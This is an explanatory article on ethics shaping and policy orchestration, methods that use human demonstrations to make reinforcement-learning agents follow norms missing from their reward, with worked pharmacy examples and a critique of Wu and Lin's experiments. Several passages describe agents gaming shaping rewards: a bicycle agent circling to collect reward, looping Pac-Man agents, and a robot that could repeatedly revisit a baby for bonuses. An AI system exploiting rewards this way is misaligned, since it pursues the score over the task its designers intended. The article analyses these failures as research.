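# Ethics shaping and policy orchestration: teaching reinforcement-learning agents ethical behaviour from human demonstrations

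## What problem do these methods address, and what terms are needed to follow them?

Ethics shaping and policy orchestration are methods for making a reinforcement-learning agent follow norms that its designers left out of its reward. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the largest total. Both methods use records of human behaviour to supply the missing norms. Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin, of National Taiwan University, proposed ethics shaping, and Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, proposed policy orchestration soon afterwards. The work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically.

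Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from two examples of unethical shortcuts. An agent rewarded only for getting a drug may rob the pharmacy, and an agent rewarded only for short travel time may pass an injured person without stopping. In both cases the agent is working correctly, but its reward includes no penalty for theft or neglect.

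Wu and Lin give two reasons against writing the missing reward terms by hand. The first is that nobody can list all the cases. Besides fetching and paying, the designer of a supermarket shopping robot would have to think of the elderly customer who needs help, the lost child and the wet floor, and then choose a sensible number for each. The second is that ethical judgements shift with the situation, so a number that was right when the designer chose it may be wrong later. This partly overlaps with the first reason, because a reward function can assign different values to different situations if someone has listed them. It is a separate objection only where the norms themselves change over time.

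### The basic terms, in one small pharmacy

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The invented example below is small enough to solve by hand, and the outcome of every action is certain.

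| State | Action | Next state | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Queue | In line | −1 |
| Entrance | Grab the drug | Outside with the drug | −1 |
| In line | Wait | At the till | −1 |
| At the till | Pay | Outside with the drug | −1 |
| Outside with the drug | Go home | Home (the end) | +10 |

The last column is the task reward, which the designer wrote for the job itself. It favours bringing the drug home and penalizes delay, but has no term for stealing.

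A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. In this pharmacy the only real choice comes at the entrance. To compare the two routes, add up their rewards with discounting: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's objective is to maximize

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

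With γ = 0.9, grabbing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and queueing is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. These are the Q-values of the two actions at the entrance. In general, Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards.

An agent that starts out ignorant has to estimate its Q-values from experience. Wu and Lin use a standard algorithm called SARSA, named after the sequence it works on: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After every step it corrects the old estimate:

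$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\big).$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The last bracket is the target, the value implied by the latest step, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose α is 0.5, the estimate for grabbing is still 0, and the agent has already learned that going home with the drug is worth 10. The first theft gives a target of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the estimate rises to 4. Further thefts raise it to 6, then 7, and so on towards 8. The agent also takes a random action now and then, so that it learns the value of queueing too.

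Q-values are not yet probabilities, and comparing an agent with people requires probabilities. Wu and Lin convert them with the Boltzmann distribution:

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the policy favours the better action. The pharmacy agent steals with probability 0.85 at τ = 2 and 0.58 at τ = 10, which is close to an even chance.

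Reward shaping means adding an extra term to the task reward during learning. It is usually used to speed up learning, since intermediate rewards help an agent whose task reward arrives only at the end. It can also change what the agent ends up doing. With a 5-point penalty for stealing, the Q-value of stealing falls from 8 to 3, below the 4.58 for queueing, so the agent queues. With a 3-point penalty, it falls only to 5, so the agent still steals. Such a penalty is a soft constraint, because the agent will still violate it if the gain is large enough, whereas an absolute ban rules out the violation whatever the gain.

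Ethics shaping is reward shaping in which the extra term comes from the gap between the agent's policy and a policy fitted to counts of human actions, which Wu and Lin write Pr_H. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

P and Q here are two probability distributions, and this Q is unrelated to Q-values. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If the agent steals 85% of the time and people steal 5% of the time, the divergence of the agent's policy from the human one is about 2.13. The divergence of the human policy from the agent's is about 1.61, so the order matters.

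### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The second technique in this story runs reinforcement learning backwards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) begins with demonstrations, records of what a person or a stand-in for one did in each state, and looks for the reward that would explain them. Since infinitely many reward functions exist, the usual method restricts the search. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, write the unknown reward as a weighted sum of features,

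$$\hat R_w(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s'),$$

where each feature φ is some measurable fact about a step and each weight *w* is a number to learn. For the pharmacy, two features will do: "the drug arrived home" and "a theft took place", each equal to 1 on the step where it happens and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm then needs a way to compare behaviours, and it uses feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that a policy produces on average:

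$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

A customer who queues delivers the drug on the fourth step and never steals, which gives (0.729, 0). A thief steals on the first step and delivers on the second, which gives (0.9, 1). The algorithm averages these totals over all the demonstrators' recorded trajectories. It then tries a set of weights, works out the best policy for them, and compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrators'. Suppose every demonstrator queued and the first guess is 10 for delivery and 0 for theft. The best policy under those weights steals, so its theft total is 1 while the demonstrators' is 0, and the theft weight has to be lowered. With a theft weight of −5, the best policy queues and the totals match.

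With the delivery weight at 10, every theft weight below −1.71, whether −2 or −2,000, produces the same honest customer, so the demonstrations alone cannot determine which weight is right. Noothigattu and colleagues note that the classic algorithm, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, returns a set of candidate weight vectors, and the designer must pick one by inspecting the resulting policies.

Running IRL alone on demonstrations of the job done properly has three problems. Wu and Lin object that recording many people at one particular task is expensive, so the data will tend to come from a few people and carry their biases. Those people may also do the task badly, and the agent would learn their inefficiency. Finally, IRL on its own handles norms that depend on history poorly. In the pharmacy example, "outside with the drug" is the same state whether or not the agent paid, so a reward attached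 to that state cannot distinguish a customer from a thief.

Their alternative is to use records of people doing any activity, such as shopping, jogging or wandering about, on the assumption that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances. Such records are easy to collect, but they don't guarantee good coverage, which is the share of the situations an agent will meet that appear in the demonstrations. IRL has an advantage here because a penalty on the feature "theft" also applies in a shop that no demonstrator entered.

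### Where demonstrations can enter

A task reward scores the agent's performance numerically, but demonstrations provide only examples of ethical behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues distinguish three stages at which a designer can combine the two objectives.

- **At the data.** Train an agent on the task reward, let it produce trajectories of its own, and pool them with the human ones. IRL on the pooled set then yields a single reward. In the pharmacy, the algorithm would look for one reward to explain a crowd of customers and thieves.
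- **At the reward.** Work out a reward or penalty from the demonstrations, add it to the task reward, and train one policy on the sum. Scale matters a good deal here. A theft weight of −2 is enough to explain the honest customers, yet an agent that adds it to the task reward will still steal, because stealing is ahead by 3.42.
- **At the policy.** Train one policy on the task reward and another on the reward inferred from the demonstrations, and combine them only when the agent acts.

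Ethics shaping compares two policies, turns the comparison into a number, and adds that number to the task reward. The agent then learns a single policy from the total. Wu and Lin count actions and never infer a reward that would explain them, so Noothigattu and colleagues are mistaken when they describe Wu and Lin's system as learning its guidelines through IRL.

Policy orchestration works at the policy level. At each step, a component called the orchestrator chooses whether the task policy or the norm-following policy acts. A shorter account, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), calls this "aggregation at the policy phase" and gives interpretability as the reason to prefer it, because an observer can see at every moment which policy is acting.

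### Precursors and the size of the field

These methods build on two lines of work from 2016. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) treated the true ethical utility function as a part of the world's state that the agent cannot observe directly. They modelled this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not know the full state and assigns probabilities to the states it might be in.

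One test of this approach used Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem by Stuart Armstrong. The agent considers it equally likely that baking someone a cake is ethical and worth 1 or that killing three people is ethical and worth 3. Acting straight away has an expected value of 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing. Asking someone first which is ethical carries no penalty and has an expected value of 2, so the best policy is to ask. In a second dilemma, Burning Room, a robot must decide how to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot.

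In both problems, the "ask" action spares the agent the hard part, which is working out what is ethical. Abel and colleagues suggest using IRL to replace asking with learning from demonstrations, but the designer still has to supply the range of ethical utility functions that the agent considers. Wu and Lin instead objected that the two problems have very few states, and they wanted tasks closer to everyday life.

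In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that machines should learn human values because programmers cannot list them exhaustively, and that stories reflect the values of the culture they come from. Their system, Quixote, turns a collection of stories into a reward for acting as the protagonist would. Georgia Tech's announcement of the same title (2016) already used the pharmacy example, in which a robot must pick up a prescription quickly and can rob the shop, deal politely with the pharmacist or wait in line.

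Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in *Learning from Stories*, tested Quixote in a grid world with a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. They merged 213 stories into a tree of 827 events and rewarded the agent for each step that advanced a story, with larger rewards for events that occur in more stories. After 200,000 rounds of training, the agent sought a prescription, withdrew money, bought the drugs and went home. Human judges compared it with an agent rewarded only for coming home with the drugs. In total across the three versions of the test, they judged Quixote's agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons and the other agent more humanlike in 20.

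That result is decent support for a narrower claim than "stories teach values". The researchers wrote the stories and matched story events to the agent's actions by hand, and they asked the judges about humanlike behaviour, which is not quite the same as ethical behaviour. Wu and Lin add that stories may lack the detail needed for tasks such as driving. A demonstration has that detail because it records an action in every state, whereas a storyteller skips whatever seems obvious.

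Research of this kind remains a small part of machine ethics. For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for papers on both subjects published before 4 January 2024. They found 605 results and kept either 62 or 48 papers; the review gives both numbers. Seven of these use IRL or its variants. The reviewers also grouped the papers by whose ethics the agent follows. They listed only three under a human expert or demonstrator, including policy orchestration. They put ethics shaping under the designer's ethics, which is fair because Wu and Lin generated their "human" data from rules they had written.

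The count is surely too low, because the search required phrases such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment" and would miss similar work under other names. Vishwanath and colleagues also found very few test settings that more than one team had used, and most teams compared their ethical agent with a baseline that had no ethics. Beating such a baseline is a weak test of a method and gives little basis for ranking methods.

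## How does ethics shaping turn records of human actions into rewards and penalties?

Ethics shaping compares the agent's policy with a human policy. It derives the agent's policy directly from its Q-values, and the human policy from records that each pair a state with the action someone took in it. Wu and Lin count these actions, convert the counts into probabilities, measure how far the agent's probabilities differ from them, and use the result to give the agent a penalty, a reward or neither.

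### From counts to a human policy

Ethics shaping counts how often people chose each action in a given state. Wu and Lin treat each record as a vote for the action, reasoning that people usually think their own choice was better than the alternatives. They convert the votes into probabilities with a formula that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013).

Griffith and colleagues had a different situation in mind. A person watches an agent learn and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". The person knows the correct answer, but noise corrupts some labels on the way to the agent, so each label is correct only with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Considered on its own, the action is optimal with probability

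$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With C = 0.8, three "right" labels and one "wrong" label, Δ is 2 and the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

Griffith and colleagues then assume that the person has only one optimal action in mind for each state. For action *a* to be that action, *a* must be optimal and every other action must not be. Multiplying those probabilities together, and dropping the factors that all actions share, gives the formula that Wu and Lin use for the fitted human policy:

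$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_{s,j}}.$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total of those values over all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Wu and Lin set C to 0.95 and call it the confidence level of the human feedback. Griffith and colleagues use C to mean how consistent the labels are, not how confident anyone is that they are correct, and they warn in a footnote against roughly Wu and Lin's reading. Using a C of 0.95 for demonstrations amounts to assuming that each state has one right action, that everybody is trying to take it, and that about one record in twenty is a slip.

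Demonstrations also don't label any actions as wrong, since nobody records the actions that people decided against. To compensate, Wu and Lin centre the counts by subtracting the average count in each state from every action's count. The resulting Δ values add up to zero, and actions chosen less often than average get negative values. Centring doesn't change the fitted policy, so raw counts would give the same Pr_H. Subtracting the same number from every count in a state multiplies every action's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their total.

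### From two policies to a reward

With both policies available, Wu and Lin compute the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the human one in the current state. Call it D. The shaping term for taking action *a* is then

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a \mid s) > \Pr_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a \mid s) < \tau_n, \\ +c_p D & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a \mid s) < \Pr_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a \mid s) > \tau_p, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

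The top line covers actions that people almost never take and the agent takes more often, so the threshold τ_n should be close to zero. Wu and Lin's examples are cutting in line and hurting people. The middle line covers actions that people nearly always take and the agent neglects, such as helping someone who is badly injured, so τ_p should be high. In all other cases the task reward is unchanged. The designer uses the scales c_n and c_p to weight the penalties and rewards.

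In the pharmacy example, suppose the records contain a single customer, who queued. At C = 0.95, a lead of one vote gives queueing a probability of 0.95 and stealing 0.05. An agent that steals 85% of the time has a divergence of 2.13 from that policy. With τ_n at 0.1, τ_p at 0.9 and both scales at 1, stealing on the first step earns −1 − 2.13 = −3.13, and queueing earns −1 + 2.13 = 1.13. The agent uses these sums in SARSA in place of the task reward. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, which is why Wu and Lin expect the method to work with a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

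### Why records of unrelated activities might be enough

The low cost in the title of Wu and Lin's paper depends on using records of people who were not doing the agent's task. The argument is roughly that people in the same state act differently when their goals differ, but a shared norm leads them to take or avoid the same action. One person turns left for the bakery and another turns right for the bus, but hardly anybody tramples a child on the way to either place. If the records cover enough goals, the goal-driven choices should spread over several actions, while the norm-driven choices should concentrate on one action or avoid one.

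The two thresholds pick out actions whose human probability is near 0 or 1, because such a probability suggests a norm. An action with a middling probability looks like a matter of errands or taste, so the rule gives it no reward or penalty. Wu and Lin insist on data from people with diverse goals, because if every recorded person were jogging, standing still would look unethical. They also restrict the method to ethical decisions that do not depend on the goal, such as helping the injured and not hitting animals. It does not cover norms that bind only people in a certain role, like a pharmacist's duty to check a prescription.

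However, while a shared norm against an action makes it rare, an action can also be rare because it is pointless, uncomfortable or unfamiliar, like walking backwards through a supermarket. The rule penalizes such actions along with cruel ones, and Glazier and colleagues later criticized the method for these false alarms.

### How the fitted policy exaggerates majorities

The argument from diverse goals also requires Pr_H to stay in the middle range when people's choices are spread out. It doesn't, and a line of algebra shows why. Wu and Lin do not draw this consequence, and the numbers below are arithmetic on their formula rather than results from their paper. Because the centred counts add up to zero, the Δ values of all the other actions sum to −Δ for the action in question. The formula then becomes

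$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}(1-C)^{-\Delta_{s,a}} = \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}.$$

At C = 0.95 the fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so each additional vote multiplies an action's odds by 19.

Suppose the records show that three people turned left at a street corner and one turned right. The average count per direction is 1, and an untrained agent chooses each of the four directions with probability 0.25. This example uses a stricter τ_n of 0.01, a τ_p of 0.9 and scales of 1.

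| Action | People | Δ | Weight, 19^Δ | Pr_H | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 2 | 361 | 0.997 | +4.51 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0028 | −4.51 |
| Ahead | 0 | −1 | 0.053 | 0.00015 | −4.51 |
| Back | 0 | −1 | 0.053 | 0.00015 | −4.51 |

A quarter of the recorded people turned right, but the fitted policy gives that choice a probability of only about 1 in 360. This is below even the strict threshold, so the agent loses 4.51 for turning right. It earns 4.51 for turning left, although that was only the more common errand.

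More data make this worse. The ratio between two actions depends only on the difference between their counts, so a split of 51 to 49 produces the same 361-to-1 odds as a split of 3 to 1. If people at a corner turn left or right purely by chance, the probability of an exact tie among 100 passers-by is about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, one direction leads by at least two people, and the rule produces a norm where none exists. With 10,000 passers-by, the probability of a tie falls to 0.8%. Wu and Lin hold that ethical decisions become clearer as more human data come in, but under their formula more data also make chance differences more likely to count as norms.

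At the other extreme, two records are enough. If two people passed through a state and both went left, the other three directions each get a probability of 0.0027 and count as violations. (A state that nobody visited gets equal probabilities and no shaping at all.)

The cause is a mismatch between the formula and the data. In the setting of Griffith and colleagues, every label is a noisy reading of one correct answer, so repeated readings should produce near-certainty, like several positive results from a reliable medical test. Three votes against one are strong evidence about which action the teacher had in mind. But people at a street corner have no single answer in mind, and ethics shaping depends on how common each action is. The formula gives the probability that an action is the one right action, and ethics shaping applies its thresholds to that probability as if it measured how many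 people take the action.

With a lower C, the same problem appears once the data include more people. At C = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5, and the one person's right turn gets a reasonable 0.22. With ten times as many people, split 30 to 10 in the same proportions, that value drops to 0.0003.

Plain shares would behave better. They do need a small correction, because an action that nobody took would have probability zero and make the divergence infinite. A common fix is to add one to every count. With counts of 300, 100, 0 and 0, the corrected shares are about 0.745, 0.25, 0.0025 and 0.0025. The rule would then penalize the two directions that nobody took out of 400 and leave right turns alone. Nothing else in ethics shaping depends on the borrowed formula, so this is a fault in one component and leaves the underlying idea intact. (The fix would not help with actions that are rare and harmless.)

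### What the size of the term depends on

The penalty should be larger for worse acts, but its size depends on the divergence, which under the borrowed formula depends heavily on how many people were recorded. For the agent choosing at random, going from 3 and 1 votes to 30 and 10 raises the divergence from 4.51 to 57.5, although the proportions are the same. A divergence of 57.5 is far more than the 10 points the pharmacy agent gets for bringing the drug home.

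Ethics shaping can penalize a minor wrong more than a serious one. Suppose the records show 40 people at a shop till, who all went to the back of the line, and four people on a railway platform, who all kept clear of the other passengers. If the agent has four actions in each place and chooses at random, the penalty is 86.9 for jumping the queue and 7.4 for shoving somebody onto the track. The scales c_n and c_p cannot correct this, because they apply to every state alike. A designer could add a separate weight for each norm, but the method was meant to spare designers that work.

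Wu and Lin suggest keeping the records for each state in a queue, so that new records push out old ones and the human policy follows current behaviour. When people abandon a norm, its penalties disappear. The queue would also limit the effect of data volume, although Wu and Lin don't propose it for that reason. A queue with room for ten records, for example, would cap any action's lead at ten votes.

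Wu and Lin present the queue as their answer to the criticism that IRL handles temporally complex norms badly. It helps with norms that change over the years, but not with norms that depend on history, because the customer and the thief are still in the same state, "outside with the drug". Even for changing norms, updating the records is not enough, because a trained agent still has Q-values from the old penalties. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) says that a change in society's norms would probably require a new dataset and training from scratch. It also points out that a regulator would have to go through the dataset to know what behaviour to expect from such an agent.

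The term also doesn't distinguish between flagged actions in the same state. D adds up the differences across all the actions, and the rule applies the whole sum as the penalty for whichever flagged action the agent takes. At the street corner, right turns contribute only 1.13 to the divergence of 4.51, while going ahead and going back contribute 1.86 each and left turns subtract 0.35. Yet the penalty for turning right is 4.51, the same as for either of the directions that nobody took. An agent that would lose too much reward by taking any of the permitted actions therefore has no reason to pick the mildest violation.

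Finally, the shaping term shrinks as the agent complies. This is partly desirable, because an agent that already acts as people do needs no correction, but it makes the scales hard to set. In the pharmacy, stealing earns 3.42 more than queueing on the task reward alone. At first the shaping term takes 2.13 from stealing and adds 2.13 to queueing, a swing of 4.26, which would be enough to make queueing the better choice if it lasted. But as the agent's Q-values adjust, its Boltzmann policy steals less often and the divergence, D, falls. Once the agent steals only half the time, D is down to 0.83 and the swing to 1.66, so stealing again earns more than queueing.

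If the estimates move in small steps, they settle where the two pressures balance, at about 6.78 for stealing and 5.80 for queueing. The Boltzmann policy at that point steals 62% of the time. Wu and Lin's agents take the action with the highest Q-value except for occasional random exploration, so this agent keeps robbing the pharmacy almost every time. A designer who worked from the penalty on the first theft would conclude that scales of about 0.8 suffice, but the agent needs scales above 2.06. Wu and Lin chose their scales by trying values and reporting the best performance, which avoids this mistake in a simulation where somebody can count the violations. That method is less help to a designer who turned to demonstrations because nobody could list the violations in advance.

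A reward that depends on the agent's current policy also changes as the agent learns. The usual convergence results for SARSA assume a fixed reward function, so they do not cover this case. Methods that adapt rewards during training face this difficulty in general. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of these methods and still describes the relationship between adaptation speed and the learner's stability as unresolved.

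### The guarantee that ethics shaping gives up

Ethics shaping uses extra reward to change the task deliberately, an effect that most designers who use reward shaping worry about. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recall an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm added a seemingly reasonable shaping reward for an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward repeatedly.

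In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to rule this out. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let the extra reward for a step be the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An appendix to *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, restates their theorem in two halves:

- **Sufficiency.** If F has this form, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.
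- **Necessity.** If F does not have this form, there is some combination of transitions and task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

Sufficiency follows from adding up the extra rewards along a route. Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. After discounting, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that in tasks that end, the final state must have potential zero, because no later step can subtract that state's potential.

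In the pharmacy example, a designer could try to encourage honesty by giving "in line" and "at the till" a potential of 5 and every other state 0. Joining the line then earns an extra reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, waiting earns −0.5, and paying earns −5. Discounted back to the entrance, these rewards cancel: 4.5 − 0.45 − 4.05 = 0. The thief's route has no extra rewards, so stealing is still worth 8 and queueing 4.58. No other choice of potentials would help, since both routes start at the entrance and end at home.

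More generally, Behboudian and colleagues explain that this kind of shaping lowers the best attainable Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Potentials affect only how quickly the agent finds the best policy. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof by Eric Wiewiora that the shaping is equivalent to adding the potentials to the agent's initial Q-values and then training on the task reward alone. Experience eventually overrides these initial values. Researchers have also built potentials from demonstrations. In the pharmacy, such a potential might lead the agent to try queueing first, but after enough training it would still steal.

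A proposition in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states that an extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every possible task reward only if all policies are optimal under the extra reward alone. A reward that expresses a norm against stealing cannot meet this condition, because it must make buying score higher than stealing. It will therefore change the optimal policies for some task rewards.

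Wu and Lin deliberately give up the theorem's guarantee in ethics shaping because it would preserve the task reward's optimal policy, which they assume is unethical. They call the task reward in their first experiment "defective".

Attempts to guarantee that arbitrary advice leaves the optimal policy unchanged confirm that this guarantee is unsuitable for ethics shaping. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier method that had claimed to provide it, and proposed a replacement in which the advice biases the agent's choices early in training and then fades out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) lists the replacement among three recent ways to use almost any shaping reward without changing the original task's optimal policy. Fading works well for a hint about the fastest route, but if advice against theft faded out, the agent would end up stealing wherever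 the original task rewarded it.

Without the theorem, ethics shaping has no proof that agents won't go round in circles to collect rewards. It has a partial safeguard, because the reward for a good deed shrinks as the agent does it more reliably and stops once the agent's probability of doing it reaches the human one. But in the pharmacy the term settled at 1.22 rather than zero, and a persistent positive reward could still encourage loops. Nor does anything confine the changes to ethical matters. A spurious norm about turning left at a corner can alter the optimal policy just as a real norm about theft can.

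Griffith and colleagues, whose formula Wu and Lin use, had argued against converting human judgements into rewards. They treated the judgements as direct evidence about which action to take, and multiplied the human policy by the agent's own. They compared this method with ordinary reward shaping in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher. When the teacher's labels were frequent and always correct, multiplying the policies scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for reward shaping, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over learning without a teacher. When labels were rare or unreliable, the reward-shaping agents could get stuck in loops, such as one Pac-Man that went back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came close.

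Those teachers were helping with the task itself, however, so the human policy and the task reward led towards the same final behaviour. In ethics the two may conflict permanently, and then the result of multiplying the agent's policy by the human policy depends on which has probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If the pharmacy agent's own policy steals 85% of the time and the human policy steals 5% of the time, the product steals 23% of the time. If the agent's temperature is lowered from 2 to 0.5, its own policy steals 99.9% of the time and the product steals 98% of the time.

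## What did the ethics-shaping experiments show?

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in three small simulated worlds of their own design. In each, they trained one SARSA agent on the task reward alone and another with the shaping term added, then counted how often each agent followed norms that the task reward leaves out. The "human" demonstrations came from programs that mostly obey those norms, not from real people. In all three tasks, the shaped agents followed the norms clearly better and lost little or no task performance.

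| Task | Task reward | Norm left out | Shaped agent compared with the plain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a Milk | +20 for the milk, −1 for any other step | Comfort crying babies, don't step on quiet ones | More babies comforted, fewer stepped on, similar learning speed |
| Driving and Avoiding | −20 for a collision, +0.5 for driving straight | Spare injured cats | Fewer cats hit, similar collisions and total reward |
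| Driving and Rescuing | The same | Pick up stranded elderly people | More people rescued, similar collisions, slightly lower total reward |

Wu and Lin present these results as learning curves and describe the differences in words. Each curve is an average over 150 runs, except those for the two counts of babies, which are averages over 1,000.

### Grab a Milk

The first task takes place in a room of 10 by 10 cells. A robot starts in one corner and has to fetch milk from the opposite corner, moving one cell at a time. The room holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's cell comforts the baby, and entering a quiet baby's cell hurts it.

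The shortest route takes 18 steps, nine in each direction, and there are 48,620 ways to order them. All of these routes earn the same task reward, so the plain agent has no reason to prefer one that spares the babies. If the babies' positions are random, a simple estimate is that it will step on about two quiet babies per trip and comfort about one crying baby by accident. An agent can reduce the harm without losing task reward by choosing a better route of the same length, so this is a fairly easy test.

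The simulated people wander at random, subject to two rules. They don't step on quiet babies, and they go and comfort a crying baby when they are next to one. They follow each rule with probability 0.95.

The shaped robot comforted more babies than these simulated people did. Wu and Lin attribute this to the way reinforcement learning passes rewards back along a route. A simulated person reacts to a crying baby only from the next cell. The robot also gets its bonus in that cell, but SARSA then raises the estimates for the cells leading up to it, so the robot learns to head for the baby from further away. Suppose the robot is six steps from the milk, the discount factor is 0.9 and comforting a baby earns a bonus of 5. A detour that adds two steps reduces the task reward by 3.37. If the robot reaches the baby on the third step, the bonus is worth 5 × 0.81 = 4.05, so the detour increases the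 total reward.

That explanation is sound, but Wu and Lin also conclude that ethics shaping can outperform human policies at good deeds. The robot did better than simulated people who wandered at random, which is little evidence of how it would compare with a person who set out to comfort babies.

### Could the robot collect the same bonus twice?

The robot's state in this task includes only its position, not which babies it has already comforted, so the shaping rule treats a second visit like the first. The robot could step off a baby's cell, step back on and collect another bonus. Wu and Lin do not discuss this possibility, which is inferred from their design.

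In the detour example, the robot reaches the baby with five steps left to the milk. Stepping off and back on delays the milk by two steps, which loses 3.74 in reward, but earns another bonus worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so a second visit increases the total reward. The robot is then in the same state as before, so the same is true of every later visit. A constant bonus would have to exceed 4.16 to make either the detour or a return visit worthwhile, because each gains one bonus for two extra steps. Any constant bonus large enough to bring the robot two steps out of its way would therefore also keep it going back and forth.

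However, the real bonus shrinks as the robot's Boltzmann policy approaches the human one, which may end the loop. How far it shrinks depends on the temperature and the scale c_p, and Wu and Lin give neither value. The robot may not need a large bonus either, because a tiny one is enough to make it choose a shortest route that passes a crying baby.

Endless loops are also unlikely in the runs Wu and Lin reported, because a robot stuck beside a baby would take far longer to fetch the milk, and they found that the extra goals did not significantly affect convergence. The robot could still have made a few repeat visits, which would inflate the number of babies comforted if Wu and Lin counted every visit. The paper doesn't specify whether they did.

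A designer could prevent the problem by adding to the state whether each of the five babies is still crying. But this would turn 100 states into 3,200, and the human records would have to cover all of them.

### The two driving tasks

In both driving tasks, the agent travels faster than the other cars on a five-lane road and can go straight or move to a neighbouring lane. It observes its own lane and the rough distance to the nearest car in that lane and in each lane beside it. The agent receives a penalty of 20 for a collision and a reward of 0.5 for each step of driving straight, so one collision cancels the reward from forty such steps.

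In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lie in some of the lanes. Wu and Lin use the cats to represent other vulnerable parties, such as people hurt in a crash. The simulated drivers avoid the cats first and other cars second, with some randomness for variety. The shaped agent hit significantly fewer cats, with no significant difference in collisions or total task reward.

Putting cats before collisions is a strange norm if taken literally, because a crash can kill people. Ethics shaping cannot reject this norm, because the human policy is fitted to the recorded drivers and will favour crashing if they crash to spare a cat. The agent's collisions did not rise noticeably, which suggests that it seldom had to choose between hitting a cat and crashing, or that the collision penalty outweighed the shaping term when it did.

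Driving and Rescuing replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in the traffic. The agent rescues them by driving through their position, which takes no time. Wu and Lin consider this harder because a driver can avoid a cat in several ways but can reach a person only by driving towards them. The shaped agent rescued significantly more people, with a similar number of collisions and a slightly lower total reward. Wu and Lin attribute the lower reward to lane changes, which is consistent with the task reward because its only term besides collisions is the 0.5 for driving straight.

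In both tasks, the agent's state also includes the distance to the nearest cat or elderly person in each of the three lanes. Wu and Lin had to decide that these distances mattered before any learning began. Without them, the agent could not have learned to treat a lane with a cat in it differently from an empty one. Ethics shaping saves the designer from choosing a reward for each norm, but the designer still has to know which information the agent's state needs to include.

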